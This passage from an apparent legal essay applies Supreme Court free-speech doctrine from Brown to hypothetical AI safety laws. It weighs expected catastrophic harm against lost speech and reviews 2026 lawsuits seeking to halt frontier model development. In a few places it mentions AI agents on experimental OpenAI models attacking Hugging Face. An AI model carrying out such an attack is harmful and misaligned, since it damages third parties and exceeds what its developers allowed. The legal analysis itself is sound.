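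The argument over effect sizes does not apply to catastrophic AI risk. Scalia could dismiss children making louder noises after a violent game as a minuscule effect, but nobody would call a pandemic minuscule. The doubt is about whether AI will cause one, and a meta-analysis cannot resolve that if it has never happened.

Mistakes about catastrophic AI risk are also harder to correct. If later research had shown that violent games did serious harm, California could have passed a new law on better evidence, though the delay would have hurt some children. The rule that courts favor free expression when the evidence is evenly balanced is easier to accept when a wrong decision does limited damage before someone can reverse it.

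### Two invented laws

Suppose a state passes two laws. The Pathogen Act forbids chatbots to discuss dangerous pathogens. The Release Act requires a developer whose model fails a government safety test to wait 60 days before releasing it.

The Pathogen Act bans a subject without taking sides, so it is what Sunstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, calls content-based but viewpoint-neutral. The Release Act may well be content-neutral and get a milder test, but it is still worth asking how it would fare under Scalia's test.

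Scalia would first ask whether the state had proved an actual problem. The obvious study for the Pathogen Act is Hong's, which found no significant effect on the main outcome. The state could fairly object that the models were old and the trial was small, but these objections show only that the danger might exist, which is not enough under strict scrutiny.

The Act would also fail because it fits its purpose poorly. It would stop a nurse from asking about the symptoms of bird flu and a student from asking about the 1918 influenza. A ban on detailed instructions for making a pathogen would restrict much less speech and prevent nearly as much harm. The Act also doesn't cover textbooks or videos, even though participants in Hong's trial found YouTube very helpful.

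The Release Act has a better chance, because the state would have evidence about the particular model it wanted to delay. The strength of that evidence depends largely on the test. A high score on exam questions is weak evidence of danger, much like the study Scalia dismissed, in which children who had just played violent video games were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state has a much stronger case if novices using the model repeatedly complete dangerous laboratory work that novices without it cannot.

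But even this law fits the evidence imperfectly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI, so delaying the public release of those models would not have stopped them. The developer could also release a model unchanged on the sixty-first day, so the state would have to show that the delay itself achieves something. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, other companies could use the time to fix theirs. If it helps people make pathogens, 60 days is probably too short to develop a vaccine. A judge following Scalia might therefore uphold the delay as a protection against cyberattacks but not against pathogens.

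Breyer would weigh the loss of speech against the benefits and consider the alternatives. He would probably strike down the Pathogen Act as well. Its purpose is extremely important, but most of the conversations it bans have nothing to do with weapons, and a narrower law would achieve almost as much.

The Release Act restricts speech much less, because people would wait two months for one model and could use others in the meantime. Breyer would want support from experts, as he had from the associations of pediatricians and psychologists in *Brown*. If government scientists and independent evaluators agreed that the model was dangerous, he would probably defer to the legislature, even though these experts would have far fewer studies to go on than the associations had.

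### Probability times magnitude

Suppose that releasing the failed model at once carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths. If the 60-day wait halves the chance, it saves 50 lives on average. Suppose also that 10 people die because doctors get a useful model two months late. The Release Act then saves a net 40 lives on average.

A more ordinary danger can have about the same expected cost:

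| Danger | Chance of the harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| Catastrophic | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Someone who weighs probability and magnitude together will treat these dangers as roughly equal. But anyone who asks only whether the state has proved that the harm will happen will act on the ordinary danger and ignore the catastrophic one, even if the catastrophic death toll is raised to a billion.

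A judge who thinks a needless restriction is much worse than an unprevented harm will want near certainty before allowing the restriction. With catastrophic AI risk, failing to prevent the harm is the worse mistake. Using the same invented figures, the wait is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 50,000.

A court could require an actual problem and still count a risk as one. A badly cracked dam is an actual problem before it bursts, and engineers can prove that the cracks are there. Similarly, a judge could accept proof that a model gives novices a dangerous ability before any of them uses it. Scalia had no reason to consider whether a risk could count in *Brown*, because California claimed that games were already harming children.

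Proof of the ability would still not establish the figure of 1 in 10,000, and nobody can now measure the true chance. The case for the Release Act depends on that chance. If it were one in a million, the wait would save half a life on average and lead to 10 deaths.

### Would weighing justify almost anything?

If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify a restriction. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths. A legislator could use this calculation to ban novels about AI takeovers, arguing that models might imitate them, or criticism of the state's safety agency, arguing that distrust makes the agency less effective. Nobody could prove that the chance was lower than one in a billion.

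This is a serious objection to bare multiplication, and an even more serious one to maximin, which is based on the worst outcome regardless of how likely it is. Tokson limits the strategy to risks that are more than trivial, and he accepts that a rule may be unjustified if it would block greater benefits. Those limits help, but they require some estimate of the probability.

One reply is that restrictions can also make a catastrophe more likely. The Pathogen Act might stop a doctor from recognising an outbreak early, and delaying AI development in one country might help a less careful developer elsewhere. Once a judge admits one-in-a-billion scenarios, both sides can offer them, so such scenarios give no clear reason to restrict anything.

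A judge can also require evidence for the probability of a harm before multiplying it by the harm's severity. Breyer's record suggests that he would. In *Holder* he refused to accept general theories about how peaceful lessons might help terrorists, even though the government was trying to prevent killings. In *Brown* he deferred only after finding substantial research and expert support. Under this approach the ban on novels fails, but a law based on repeated laboratory trials could survive.

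The requirement gives no weight to a real danger that produces no evidence in advance. It also brings back a demand for proof, though a lower one than Scalia's, and judges would disagree about how much to require. These drawbacks seem acceptable when a law restricts speech, because without some minimum of evidence, the legislator who tells the most frightening story would win.

Better estimates may come from people with money at stake. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that insurers, governments and AI companies will need to estimate catastrophic losses even if regulation stays light. An insurer's price would be useful to a judge because an insurer that sets it too low loses money. But if Anthropic is right that the whole industry might be unable to cover the worst incidents, insurers may never price the largest risks.

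### The suit to halt AI development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want the court, without waiting for a new law, to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models, Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

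The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute about business practices that was not written for AI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, and cite both past incidents and the danger of future harm. They also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work. That claim matters because private groups generally have to show a loss of their own before they can sue.

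In *Brown*, the companies sued, and California had to justify a law that its legislature had passed. Here the nonprofits are suing, so they bear the burden of proof whether or not AI output is speech, and they should lose if the evidence is unclear. They also have no legislative finding of catastrophic danger to which a judge could defer, so neither Breyer's argument for trusting elected legislators nor the rule in *Turner* about predictive judgments helps them.

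The remedy the nonprofits want is also much broader than the harm they can document. The Hugging Face attack might justify an order making OpenAI secure its test environments. To justify stopping five companies from building any new frontier model, the nonprofits need the forecasts as well. The companies could add that such an order would restrict speech before anyone had made it, and cite Kogan's argument that the risk is too speculative. Even before the nonprofits filed, lawyers doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

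States can sue more easily because they can act to protect the public without showing a loss of their own. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on the same competition law and on nuisance, but it concerns one company and a documented event. Eight other states want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Their case requires a prediction much like the nonprofits'.

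Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked for an order barring the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge had not yet ruled on Florida's request.
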